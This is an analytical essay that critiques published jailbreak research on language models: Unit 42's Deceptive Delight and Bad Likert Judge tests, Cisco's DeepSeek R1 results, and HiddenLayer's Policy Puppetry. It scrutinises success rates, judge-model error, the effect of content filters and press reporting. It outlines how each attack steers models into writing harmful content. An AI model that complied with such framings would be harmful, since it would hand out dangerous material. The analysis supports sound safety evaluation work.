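Even a modest similarity between related attempts removes most of the apparent precision. Testing more topics would have improved the precision, but more repeats would hardly have helped. Anyone with the full results could calculate the right margin of error in minutes. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that takes a table with one row per result and can treat related attempts as a group.

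Unit 42's main finding still holds, because even 50% is far above 5.8%. But if another firm reported 58% or 72% for its own technique on its own topics, the difference from Unit 42's result could easily be due to the topics.

The margin also accounts only for chance in drawing these 40 topics rather than 40 similar ones. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate for a wider population of requests, which the tester should define. Unit 42 wrote its topics by hand and did not say what population they represent, so we can't calculate how far the 65% applies to other requests.

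The missing results by topic would also show how many of the 40 topics a patient attacker could eventually get a model to write about. If every attempt had the same 64.6% chance of success, 25 attempts on a topic would almost never all fail, so the technique would eventually work on every topic. If it always worked on some topics and never on others, about 35% of the topics would be safe however often the attacker tried. Both cases produce the same average of 64.6%. In the experiments by Maple and colleagues, at least one PAIR setting worked on 88% of the requests, more than twice the average rate.

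### Filters off

Unit 42 turned off the content filters to test the models' safety training alone, so how well the result applies to a reader's system depends on which models that system uses and where they run.

Running without a filter is ordinary for the open models in the test, since anyone can download and run them that way. It was much less ordinary on Azure, where Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, as it stood around the time of the test, every customer could make the filters stricter or looser, but turning them off needed Microsoft's approval, and only customers with a managed account could apply for full control. Most businesses on Azure therefore could not have recreated Unit 42's conditions.

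Google has since turned off the additional filters on its Gemini models by default for developers. Google's *Safety settings* attributes this default to the models' "inherent safety", although Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A developer who keeps the default settings is therefore fairly close to Unit 42's test conditions, though with much newer models.

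The main problem for the reader is that Unit 42 makes claims about filters that this test, run with filters off, can't support. It writes that Deceptive Delight is more likely to mislead a filter because the harmless content distracts from the rest, yet content filters are also the first defence it recommends. Both could be right if filters catch most of these responses, but fewer than they would without the harmless content. Running the same conversations again with the filters on would have settled this, and Unit 42 did measure the effect of filters in its next test, on Bad Likert Judge.

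### Models unnamed

Unit 42 says it left out the models' names because it could not test every model and did not want to "cast any false impression on any AI provider".

The first reason is weak on its own, since a firm can name the models it tested and say that it did not test the others, but it makes more sense combined with the second. Readers might well conclude from a list of eight susceptible models that a ninth was safe, when nobody had tested it. News reports would also have turned the results into a ranking, and 40 topics are too few to rank the middle models reliably. Developers update their models often, but a bad score would stay attached to a product's name. Naming the weakest model could also help attackers choose a target.

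But a company using the most susceptible model in October 2024 could not have learned this from the post. Outsiders also could not repeat the test on the same models, or check a few months later whether the developers had improved them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a success rate has to be read together with the target model's configuration, such as how much randomness it uses when it picks words, but Unit 42's readers don't know the configurations or which models were tested.

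The worry about false impressions is also less convincing at the two ends of the range. Take the most pessimistic view of the data, in which each model has only 40 real observations. The standard error of the difference between two models is then

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 40 + 0.806 × 0.194 / 40) ≈ 10 points,

so the margin is about ±20 points. The gap between the best and worst models was 32.6 points, too large to put down to the luck of the topics. Unit 42 could have said with some confidence that one of these models was safer than another against this technique, and that is probably what a customer would most like to know.

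Unit 42 could have disclosed more without publishing a full ranking. It could have listed the eight models alphabetically, without matching them to their scores, so that customers knew whether theirs was among them, or said which scores belonged to open models and which to proprietary ones. Anonymity is easier to defend if the developers learn the results privately and can act on them, but the post mentions only that Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies.

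On balance, the models' anonymity harmed readers more than it protected developers. Unit 42 did not always keep models anonymous, and it named DeepSeek's models when it used Deceptive Delight against them in January 2025.

### How the press reported it

Unit 42 mentions the disabled filters three times in its post, including in the summary at the top, so a journalist who read only the first page would have seen this detail. Four of the five news reports compared here omit it.

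SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* puts the 65% figure right under its headline. Silicon.eu's *New Jailbreaking Technique ‘Deceptive Delight’ Discovered* states that the technique can bypass "the security measures" of eight models, which is wrong if those measures include filters. Lakshmanan (2024), in *Researchers Reveal ‘Deceptive Delight’ Method to Jailbreak AI Models*, gives the more exact 64.6% and repeats Unit 42's advice to use a content filter. Readers of that article could reasonably assume that the tested models already had one.

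| Report | Success rate | Gives the 5.8% baseline? | Mentions that filters were off? | Mentions that models were unnamed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC Media | 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SecurityWeek | 65% | No | No | Yes |
| ITPro | 65% | Yes | No | No |
| Silicon.eu | 65% | Yes | No | No |
| Lakshmanan | 64.6% | No | No | No |

ITPro refers to "popular LLMs" and adds that the technique had a success rate above 80% against specific models. Its readers might well think of ChatGPT, but Unit 42's post doesn't connect any of the figures to ChatGPT. SecurityWeek and Lakshmanan quote the "attention span" passage at length without indicating that it was a conjecture.

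SC Media's report is by far the best of the five, but it makes a doubtful comparison between the 65% and Pillar Security's finding that about 20% of real-world jailbreak attempts succeed. Pillar's figure covers many techniques, used by people of unknown skill on deployed products that may well have had filters, whereas Unit 42's covers one technique, which its inventors ran on models without filters. The two percentages therefore can't show that Deceptive Delight is three times as effective as what attackers were already doing.

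## Bad Likert Judge: Unit 42's test of December 2024 and its conflicting figures

Unit 42 published its second named technique, Bad Likert Judge, about ten weeks after Deceptive Delight. PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* dates the post to 31 December 2024, while Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* dates it to 30 December. Unit 42 improved on its previous test by checking its judge model against human labels and running the attack a second time with content filters on. But the post gives two different figures for how much the technique raises the success rate, and its figure for the filters can't be right as printed.

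### The technique

A Likert scale, named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, is a questionnaire scale on which people rate how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. A typical one runs from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". People who use a language model to judge jailbreaks often give it a similar scale for rating harmfulness.

Bad Likert Judge gives this grading job to the model under attack. The attacker asks it to grade responses for harmfulness, then to write examples that would earn each grade. The example for the top grade may contain material the model would have refused to write if asked directly.

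Unit 42 argues that a model able to grade harmful content must have learned what makes content harmful, and that an indirect request can draw on this knowledge without triggering a refusal. The first claim is hard to dispute, but grading takes less knowledge than writing. Most people can tell a detailed recipe from a vague one without being able to cook the dish. To write harmful examples, the model needs the ordinary knowledge from its training text, which safety training leaves in place. The grading task may therefore matter mainly as a pretext for writing them. Unit 42 could have tested this by asking for the same examples under a different pretext, but it reports no such comparison.

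Developers can't easily train the grading ability away, because many of them rely on language models to judge other models, as Unit 42 did in this test. Testers have adopted the technique as a routine check. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, lists it among the built-in attacks, and Promptfoo's *Likert-based Jailbreaks Strategy* describes a version that fits into a single message.

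### What the 1,440 cases were

Unit 42 tested six models, which it again numbered instead of naming, in eight categories. Seven cover harmful content: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, illegal activities and malware. In the eighth, system prompt leakage, the attacker tries to get the model to reveal its system prompt.

Unit 42 drew up a list of topics for each category, which produced "a dataset of 1,440 cases". Unit 42 doesn't say how many topics there were, how often it repeated each one, or whether 1,440 is the total for all six models or the number for each model.

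The published percentages help a little here. If 1,440 were the total, divided evenly, each model would have faced

1,440 / (6 × 8) = 30

attempts per category. A success rate based on 30 attempts can only move in steps of 3.3 percentage points, so it could be 10% or 13% but not 11%. Unit 42 reports 11% for illegal activities on Model 5, and several of its other figures, such as 85%, 88% and 95%, are equally impossible with 30 attempts. Either the categories had different sizes, then, or each model went through all 1,440 cases. The word "dataset" fits the second reading better. In that case the experiment had 8,640 attempts, slightly more than the Deceptive Delight test. But without the number of topics nobody can estimate a margin of error, even as roughly as for Deceptive Delight.

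The technique allows one or two extra messages when the first answer isn't detailed enough, but Unit 42 doesn't say whether the direct requests in the baseline also got a second attempt.

### 60 or 75?

Unit 42 states in the summary of its post that the technique raises the attack success rate (ASR) by "more than 60%" on average, but in the main text it gives the average increase as "over 75 percentage points". It doesn't explain the difference.

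Taken literally, a 60% increase would raise a success rate of 12% to only about 19%. The charts show much larger rises, so Unit 42 must have meant percentage points in both places, and the two figures are about 15 points apart.

Unit 42's own results rule out the larger figure, an average rise of 75 points across all six models. In its chart, Model 6 rose 28.2 points, from 59.4% to 87.6%. Model 5 reached only 36.9%, according to SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them*, so it rose by at most 36.9 points. The other four would have needed to rise by about 96 points on average, but no model got above 87.6%.

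Unit 42 printed enough figures beside its charts to reconstruct what probably happened. It gives each model's average ASR over the eight categories, the result for system prompt leakage, and most of the baselines. To leave out system prompt leakage, one multiplies the average by eight, subtracts the leakage result, and divides by seven. For Model 1 this gives

(8 × 81 − 100) / 7 ≈ 78.3%.

The table does the same for all six models. Only the second and third columns and Model 6's baseline are Unit 42's own figures. The other values are reconstructed from rounded figures, so each could be off by about half a point.

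| Model | Published average, eight categories | System prompt leakage | ASR without leakage | Baseline without leakage | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% | 78.3% | 0% | 78.3 |
| 2 | 72% | 0% | 82.3% | 0.9% | 81.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 0% | 83.4% | 3.7% | 79.7 |
| 4 | 74% | 0% | 84.6% | 2.9% | 81.7 |
| 5 | 32% | 0% | 36.6% | 5.7% | 30.9 |
| 6 | 77% | 0% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 28.6 |
| **Mean** | **68.2%** | | **75.5%** | **12.1%** | **63.4** |

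The mean rise of about 63 points agrees with "more than 60%". The figure of "over 75 percentage points" probably comes from the mean ASR of about 75%. If so, the writer mistook the final success rate for the increase over the baseline.

There is good evidence that Unit 42 left system prompt leakage out of its main comparison, although it doesn't say so. It reports that Model 4 had the largest rise, more than 80 points, which matches the table above. With leakage included, Model 1 would have had the largest rise, at 81 points, and Model 4's would have been about 72. The chart's figures for Model 1 (77.7%) and Model 6 (87.6%) also match the reconstruction to within rounding.

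SC Media reports a mean ASR of 71.6% across the six models, about four points below the reconstruction, but doesn't show its calculation. With that figure, the mean rise would be just under 60 points. The reconstruction could therefore be wrong by a few points somewhere in Models 2 to 4, but neither average puts the rise near 75 points.

Leaving out system prompt leakage is defensible, because it isn't harmful content in the way the other seven categories are. The results were also odd, with Model 1 going from 0% to 100% while the other five stayed at 0% because, according to Unit 42, their answers were too generic to do harm. Unit 42 doesn't say whether it compared Model 1's answers with the real instructions, and a language model can make up plausible ones. Still, the omission raises the mean ASR from 68.2% to 75.5%, and Unit 42 should have said so.

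### Models 5 and 6

The attack success rate rose by about 80 percentage points for four of the six models and by about 30 for the other two, so no model was close to the average increase. The two smaller increases had opposite causes.

Model 5 resisted much of the attack. The technique reached 93% on hate and more than 75% on harassment, but harassment had a baseline of 40% on this model anyway. Since the average over all eight categories was only 32%, the remaining five kinds of harmful content can't have averaged much more than

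(8 × 32 − 93 − 75) / 5 ≈ 18%.

An attacker who wanted malware or weapons instructions from Model 5 would therefore have failed most of the time. These are arguably the categories where success matters most, since anyone can write an insult without help. Model 5 also shows that a developer could train a model to largely withstand this technique in 2024, before Unit 42 published it.

Model 6 answered between 20% and 80% of direct requests in every harmful category without a jailbreak, and it accounts for nearly 10 of the 12 points in the mean baseline. The other five models answered fewer than 3% of direct requests on average. Because Model 6's baseline was already so high, the technique raised its rate the least. Ranking the models by that increase would therefore make the least safe model look like the safest.

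### The judge's error rates

The judge model graded each response from 1 to 3. A refusal or harmless answer got 1, a relevant answer without enough detail to do harm got 2, and very specific information or detailed steps got 3. Presumably only a 3 counted as a success.

For Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 had relied on other people's evidence that judge models work. This time it assembled a set of responses, graded them by hand, and compared the judge's grades with its own. The judge had an average precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the responses it passed as successful jailbreaks were successful according to the human grade. Its recall was 0.83, meaning that it found 83% of the real successes. The two kinds of error almost cancel out. For every 100 real successes in this set, the judge would have reported

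100 × 0.83 / 0.85 ≈ 98.

The judge's error rates on the hand-graded set can't have held in the actual test. It passed 83% of the real successes in that set and a smaller share of the failures. At those rates, the measured success rate couldn't exceed 83% even if every attack worked, yet it was 87.6% for Model 6, and 95% for harassment on that model. The judge's precision and recall, combined with its accuracy of 0.85, also imply that it wrongly passed about 13% of the failures in the hand-graded set. But Model 1's baseline was 0% in every category, so the judge passed none of those responses.

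The published error rates are averages over categories, so these limits are approximate. Even so, the judge evidently treated the real responses differently from the hand-graded ones. The difference at the low end is probably harmless, because plain refusals are easy to recognise. At the high end, the judge either caught a larger share of the successes than it had among the hand-graded responses, or counted a larger share of the failures as successes, which would make the headline figure too high. Unit 42 doesn't say how many responses it graded by hand, or whether any of them came from Bad Likert Judge attacks.

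*LLM Judges Fail to Reliably Measure Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that judge models did only slightly better than a coin flip on average in adversarial safety tests, and warns that an attack may appear more successful only because it exploits the judge's false positives. Unit 42 was probably sensible to use a graded scale, though. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a comparison of multi-turn attacks, recounted the successes and kept only those on which three judges agreed. Success rates fell most for attacks originally evaluated with permissive yes-or-no judges, while rates from a judge that gave scores were more stable.

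### The test with filters on

Unit 42 reports that content filters reduced the attack success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points, which is its most useful result for someone who uses a chatbot at work. It measured this by repeating the attack with every filter the AI services offered, on both prompts and responses, at the strongest setting. The Deceptive Delight test did not include this measurement.

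That is impossible, because a success rate can't fall by more percentage points than it started with, and no model had an average ASR above 87.6% before the filters were turned on.

The natural correction is to read the figure as a relative fall, so that the filters stopped 89.2% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The remaining success rate is then

75.5% × (1 − 0.892) ≈ 8%.

Unit 42 might instead have calculated the relative fall for each model and averaged the six results. The remaining success rate would then depend on which models the attacks that still succeeded came from, but it would lie between about 4% and 9.5%, so the rate is below 10% under either calculation.

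This matters more to users of deployed products than the 60 or the 75, because those figures describe a model without one of its usual layers of protection. With the strictest filters, Bad Likert Judge worked less often on these six models than plain requests did with no filter, largely because of Model 6.

The 8% success rate is close to a best case for defenders, since most products presumably run weaker filters. An attacker can also retry, and ten independent attempts with an 8% chance each would succeed at least once about 57% of the time. The real chance depends on whether the attacks that got through clustered in a category that the filters covered badly, but Unit 42 shows the filtered results by model, not by category.

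Strict filters also block harmless requests. Unit 42 gives no figure for this in its post on Bad Likert Judge, but it measured this in a later study, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, completed before 10 March 2025. It compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings, with the same language model on each. The researchers sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts. They chose the jailbreak prompts from a public collection because human reviewers had confirmed that they had worked before.

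| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmful responses missed by the output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 5 of 14 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 1 of 14 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 6 of 14 |

The last column comes from a separate run with the input filters off. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, which left 14 for the output filters to catch. (Elsewhere in the same post Unit 42 gives much lower counts for what the output filters blocked. The ones used here at least add up to 123.)

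The three platforms differed too much for a single percentage to describe how well "content filters" work. At its strictest setting, Platform 1's input filter blocked barely half of a set of known jailbreaks. Platform 3's blocked nearly all of them, but it also blocked 95 ordinary mathematics questions, and a business using it would probably soon relax the setting. Platform 2's blocked almost as many jailbreaks with very few false alarms.

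All 123 jailbreak prompts were single messages, so the study doesn't show how these filters would handle an attack like Bad Likert Judge, which spreads the harmful request over a conversation. The earlier 89.2% is still the better evidence for that, even though its unit is wrong.

### How the figures spread

News outlets that used Unit 42's summary repeated its headline figure of 60, while writers who used the main text repeated the 75 given there.

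The Hacker News, PYMNTS and SC Media all gave the rise as "more than 60%". Montalbano gave the same figure in a Dark Reading article, *‘Bad Likert Judge’ Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs*, but the line below the headline gave it as a 60% higher likelihood of "a successful cyberattack". Unit 42 did not measure the likelihood of cyberattacks. Its test counts an attempt as successful if, for example, the chatbot writes a hateful message.

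Salminen and Swaroop of the law firm Hogan Lovells repeated the 75 figure in *Cybersecurity researchers discover “Bad Likert Judge,” a new AI jailbreaking technique*, writing that the technique increased the success rate by an average of 75%. They left out the word "points", which adds a second error, because the reconstructed increase relative to the baseline is more than 500%.

Techopedia reported the 75% figure in two ways, first as an increase and then, in its list of key points, as "an average 75% success rate". The second version differs from Unit 42's wording but is probably correct.

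| Report | Figure for the attack | Figure for the filters | Treatment of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | Rise of more than 60% | Fall of 89.2 points | Names six companies |
| Montalbano | Rise of more than 60% | Fall of 89.2 points | Names the same six |
| SC Media | Rise of more than 60%; average ASR of 71.6% | Fall of 89.2% | Says they are anonymous |
| PYMNTS | Rise of more than 60% | None | Says they are anonymous |
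| Techopedia | Rise of 75%; average ASR of 75% | Fall of 89.2% | Says they are anonymous |
| Salminen and Swaroop | Rise of 75% | Fall of 89.2% | Does not name them |

None of the six pointed out that Unit 42's figures conflicted. Three changed the impossible 89.2 points to a plausible 89.2%, but they may have regarded the two as the same.

The Hacker News and Montalbano both write that the six models came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, but Unit 42's post doesn't name the companies. Both outlets may have drawn on an earlier version of the post, or one may have followed the other. Dark Reading also put OpenAI in its headline, which gives the sort of impression Unit 42 said it wanted to avoid.

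Techopedia was the only one of the six to try the technique. It tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT 4o-mini and DeepSeek in early January 2025 and called the attack "100% effective on all three models". But it found the answers general and not very alarming, and Gemini refused to write malicious code. Most of these answers would probably have scored a 2 on Unit 42's three-level scale, meaning relevant but not detailed enough to be harmful, and would have counted as failed attacks.

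Unit 42 repeated the impossible figure in a later post, *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. The post advises companies to use the strongest filter settings because these can reduce success rates "by an average of 89.2 percentage points".

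## Unit 42's tests of DeepSeek and consumer chatbots

In 2025 Unit 42 published two tests of systems closer to what people actually use. In one, it tested a model and named DeepSeek as the developer, but gave no success rates. In the other, it tested 17 popular AI web products with whatever safeguards their operators had in place, and reported success rates without naming the products.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

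In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that anyone can download. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a public ranking based on users' votes, according to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Unit 42's post was online by the morning of 31 January, at most about two weeks after the release, which left little time for a test on the scale of the earlier ones.

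Unit 42 used Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Microsoft's Crescendo, and all three worked. Bad Likert Judge produced malicious code, methods for stealing data and phishing emails. Crescendo produced instructions for an incendiary weapon, and also worked for drugs, misinformation, hate speech and violence. Deceptive Delight produced code for attacking databases and for running commands on other people's computers. The quality varied. The first answer to Bad Likert Judge was too general to be useful and became specific only after more prompts, and Unit 42 called one Deceptive Delight script "semi-rudimentary". Unit 42 doesn't report running any of the code.

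Unit 42 reports "high bypass/jailbreak rates" but doesn't give the rates or say how many attempts it made, how many failed, or how it judged the answers. One success per topic would be enough to support everything in the post. The post shows that the techniques worked, with "minimal modifications", on a model that came out after Unit 42 had announced two of the techniques.

Unit 42 tested one of the largest "distilled" models rather than R1 itself, and did not say which one. DeepSeek made six of these by training existing open models on 800,000 examples produced with R1. The largest is built on Meta's Llama and the next largest on Alibaba's Qwen, so the tested model was probably another company's model with extra training. It also missed part of R1's safety training, because DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safe answers during reinforcement learning but skipped that stage for the distilled models.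 Unit 42 could easily have named the model. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a study published the next month by the research organisation FAR.AI, identifies its distilled model as R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so anyone can download the same one.

The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem. Unit 42 shows only one direct request, for a phishing email, which the model refused. But *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled Llama model gave unsafe answers to about 78% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of Unit 42's listed scenarios were about cyberattacks, so if Unit 42 used the same model or a similar one, some of its requests might have worked without any jailbreak.

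### Other measurements of R1

The networking and security company Cisco tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and published its results also on 31 January, going by the date in Fortune (2025). An automated program searched for jailbreaks for 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests and found one for every request. Cisco reported this as an ASR of 100%.

Cisco defines its ASR as the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, but doesn't say how many tries the program had. The figure is therefore closer to an "at least one success" rate than to the averages in Unit 42's laboratory tests. Fifty requests is a small sample, but since all 50 succeeded, a true rate much below 94% is unlikely.

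The comparison with other models is less clear than the headlines suggested. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 13 and 18 of the 50 requests. But Futurism reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, so R1 and Llama differed by only two requests.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. The Llama result counts against this, because SecurityWeek identifies the model as the 405B version, which was Meta's largest at the time and expensive to train. Filters may explain the results better, because anyone can run open models like R1 and Llama without one, while outsiders can use o1 and Claude only through a service that may have its own safeguards. However, Cisco doesn't say how it ran R1.

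Cisco gives no baseline either, but DeepSeek later published something close to one. Without a filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to 65% of HarmBench requests, or 42% counting only its final answers and not its visible reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this mainly to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. R1 might therefore have answered many of Cisco's 50 requests without a jailbreak, depending on how many concerned copyright.

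Different collections of jailbreaks gave very different rates for the same model:

| Test | ASR on R1 | ASR on an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 100% | 26% (o1) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 73.9% | 56.6% (o3-mini) |
| DeepSeek, without its filter | 85.9% | 12.1% (o1) |
| DeepSeek, with its filter | 4.3% | |

R1 without a filter did worse than the OpenAI model in every test, but the gap ranged from 17 to 74 percentage points. Results for V3, DeepSeek's earlier model, varied even more. Its ASR was 36.4% in DeepSeek's test and 84.6% in Zhou and colleagues' test, where V3 did worse than R1.

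These figures also bear on an assumption in Unit 42's post. Unit 42 wrote that it had "no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently" from its distilled model. For the bare models, this is about right. Zhou and colleagues measured an ASR of 74.6% for the distilled Llama model, almost the same as for R1. (Another table in their paper implies 71.3% and 66.8%, which is still fairly close.)

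Unit 42's assumption looks wrong for DeepSeek's own chatbot, because DeepSeek runs a separate filter there. In DeepSeek's own tests, the filter cut unsafe responses to jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. Those tests include comparison data from April 2025, so the filter may have been weaker or absent in January. DeepSeek also tested the filter by attaching ready-made jailbreak text to harmful questions, and a multi-turn attack could well get past it more often. Still, Unit 42 could have checked its assumption by trying the same conversations on DeepSeek's website.

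### Seventeen web products

Unit 42's study of consumer products has much better measurements. Unit 42 chose 17 text and chatbot products from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's list of the 50 most popular AI web products. The results describe the products as of 10 November 2024, seven weeks before Unit 42 announced Bad Likert Judge. Testers entered the attacks by hand on each product's website, using the default model, and judged the answers themselves. Human judging avoids the errors of a judge model, but Unit 42 doesn't describe how the testers settled doubtful cases.

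They tried six single-message strategies, plus Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge. Each strategy had five prompts, which the testers repeated five times. There were eight goals. Five were kinds of harmful content: self-harm, malware, hate, indiscriminate weapons and crime. The other three were leaks of the system prompt, of training data and of personal information. Taken literally, Unit 42's description implies

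17 products × 8 strategies × 8 goals × 25 attempts = 27,200

attempts. That is a remarkable amount of typing, but the published percentages do fit these numbers. For instance, the best strategy for leaking system prompts succeeded 9.9% of the time, which is 42 out of 17 × 25 = 425.

The study does not include Deceptive Delight, although Unit 42 had announced it less than three weeks before the cut-off date. Unit 42 says it used the two multi-turn strategies it had found most effective. Deceptive Delight may have done worse in an early trial, or Unit 42 may not have tried it.

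The two multi-turn techniques worked, but two simpler strategies worked better. The table shows the range across goals for the single-message strategies and the average over the five kinds of harmful content for the multi-turn techniques.

| Strategy | Messages | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | One | 52.1–73.9% |
| Role play | One | 48.5–69.9% |
| Bad Likert Judge | Several | 45.9% |
| Crescendo | Several | 43.2% |
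| "Do anything now", an old persona trick | One | 7.5–9.2% |

Storytelling, a single-message strategy, had a higher success rate on its worst goal than Bad Likert Judge, a multi-turn strategy, had on average. Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that multi-turn strategies are generally more effective at producing harmful content, with success rates of 39.5–54.6% against 20.7–28.3% for single-message strategies. The single-message figures are averages over all six strategies, including the old persona trick and one for extracting training data, which never produced any harmful content. Unit 42 concedes that its selection of strategies may have biased the comparison.

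A fairer comparison is between the best two techniques of each kind. Storytelling and role play averaged at least 50%, even using the lowest figure for each, while Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo averaged about 45%. An ordinary made-up story would therefore have worked at least as well as either named technique for jailbreaking a popular chatbot in November 2024.

The 2.7-point difference between Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo is too small to mean much. Each technique had 2,125 attempts to elicit harmful content, and even if all of these were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±3 points.

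Attempts to extract private data nearly always failed. Bad Likert Judge extracted a system prompt in about two of 425 attempts, and Crescendo in none. In the laboratory, Bad Likert Judge had succeeded at this 100% of the time on one of six models. Neither technique extracted any training data or personal information. The training-data trick succeeded in 2.4% of attempts, or about ten. Unit 42 found only one product vulnerable to it, so the success rate must have been about 40% on that product and zero on the other 16. In the example Unit 42 shows, the leaked text came from a public educational website.

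Unit 42's main finding, that all 17 products were "vulnerable to jailbreaking in some capacity", is much less informative than the success rates. Each product faced 1,000 attempts to obtain harmful content. Even if each attempt had only an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

### Products and laboratory models

Bad Likert Judge is the only Unit 42 technique with published success rates for both laboratory tests and deployed products. The published laboratory figures conflict, so the ones given here are reconstructions.

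| Target | Filters | ASR of Bad Likert Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Six models | Off | About 75% |
| 17 web products | Whatever the operator used | 45.9% |
| Six models | Strictest settings | Below 10% |

The middle figure is the best available estimate for an ordinary chatbot in late 2024. The laboratory rate without filters therefore appears to have overstated the risk for users of typical products, and few operators appear to have had protection as good as the strictest filters. But the models, requests and judges also differed between the two tests, so filters may not explain the whole difference.

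Unit 42 didn't publish a success rate for direct requests to the 17 products. In the laboratory, one of the six models had answered 59% of direct requests. If several products ran on a model like that, much of the 45.9% would have happened without the technique. Unit 42 also anonymised the products and didn't publish individual success rates, so readers can't tell which were safer.

### Newer models

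Unit 42 has apparently not published reruns of Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge or Crescendo on newer models. Its March 2025 comparison of cloud filters used only single-message jailbreaks. Its March 2026 paper, *Open, Closed and Broken*, uses a different method, in which a program rewords a forbidden question many times. The paper covers four unnamed models released in 2024 and 2025, including one content filter.

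The researchers asked about four kinds of explosive weapon, with 100 rewordings for each. One open model answered 1–4% of them and another 20–75%. A closed model answered 5–16% for three of the weapons and 90% for the fourth. An answer counted as a success if it contained information about the weapon's ingredients. For some weapons, any encyclopedia describes these in general terms, so the 90% may be less alarming than it looks. Unit 42 says it found similar rates in 2024 on a model from the same family, about four releases older. It warns that this was not a controlled comparison, but it has published nothing closer to a follow-up.

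Other testers have named the models they tested. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a Cisco study in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time over multiple turns. On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. Multi-turn attacks still worked in 2026, but these figures don't show how well Unit 42's own techniques would do.

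Developers now differ greatly in how well their models resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four leading models by estimating the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test.

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro model and reported in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every direct harmful request. R1 had refused far fewer such requests. Jailbreaks still succeeded against V4-Pro 98–100% of the time, and one that was already public, written for the previous model, worked unchanged.

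## Policy Puppetry: HiddenLayer's claim of a universal bypass, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 the AI security firm HiddenLayer announced Policy Puppetry, a prompt template that it said could get "practically any form of harmful content" out of every major model. No other firm in this series claimed as much. HiddenLayer named 21 models but published no success rates, whereas Unit 42 had published success rates for models it would not name.

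McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, describe a technique that disguises a harmful request as configuration for the model and combines this with role-play, which they call "well-known". Unlike Unit 42's techniques, it needs only one message.

### Twenty-one times "Yes"

The results fill one table, in which the only column of findings has the heading "Effective". Every entry is a "Yes". Grouped by company, they look like this:

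| Company | "Yes" | "Yes (with minor adjustments)" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **3** |

More than half of the table's 21 entries come from OpenAI and Meta, and Microsoft's entry, Copilot, runs on OpenAI's models. Related models tend to share weaknesses, so the entries are less varied than they seem.

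The three exceptions are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, all of which reason at length before answering. McCauley and colleagues call the necessary changes "minor" in the table, but later describe the versions for o1 and Gemini 2.5 as "quite a bit more complex".

HiddenLayer also wavers between "all" and "almost all". The title refers to "All Major LLMs", and the summary claims that a single prompt can work on all the major models. In the discussion of results, however, HiddenLayer reports that one unmodified prompt works on "almost all" of them, and it repeats "almost all" in the conclusion. The two claims can be partly reconciled, since the evidence supports "all" for a template that the attacker adapts and "almost all" for an unchanged prompt. The summary's claim about a single prompt is therefore wrong.

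HiddenLayer's main warning depends on the stronger version of the claim. McCauley and colleagues write that attackers now have a "point-and-shoot approach" that works even if they don't know which model they are attacking. But someone attacking o1 or Gemini 2.5 had to know, because each model needed its own version of the prompt.

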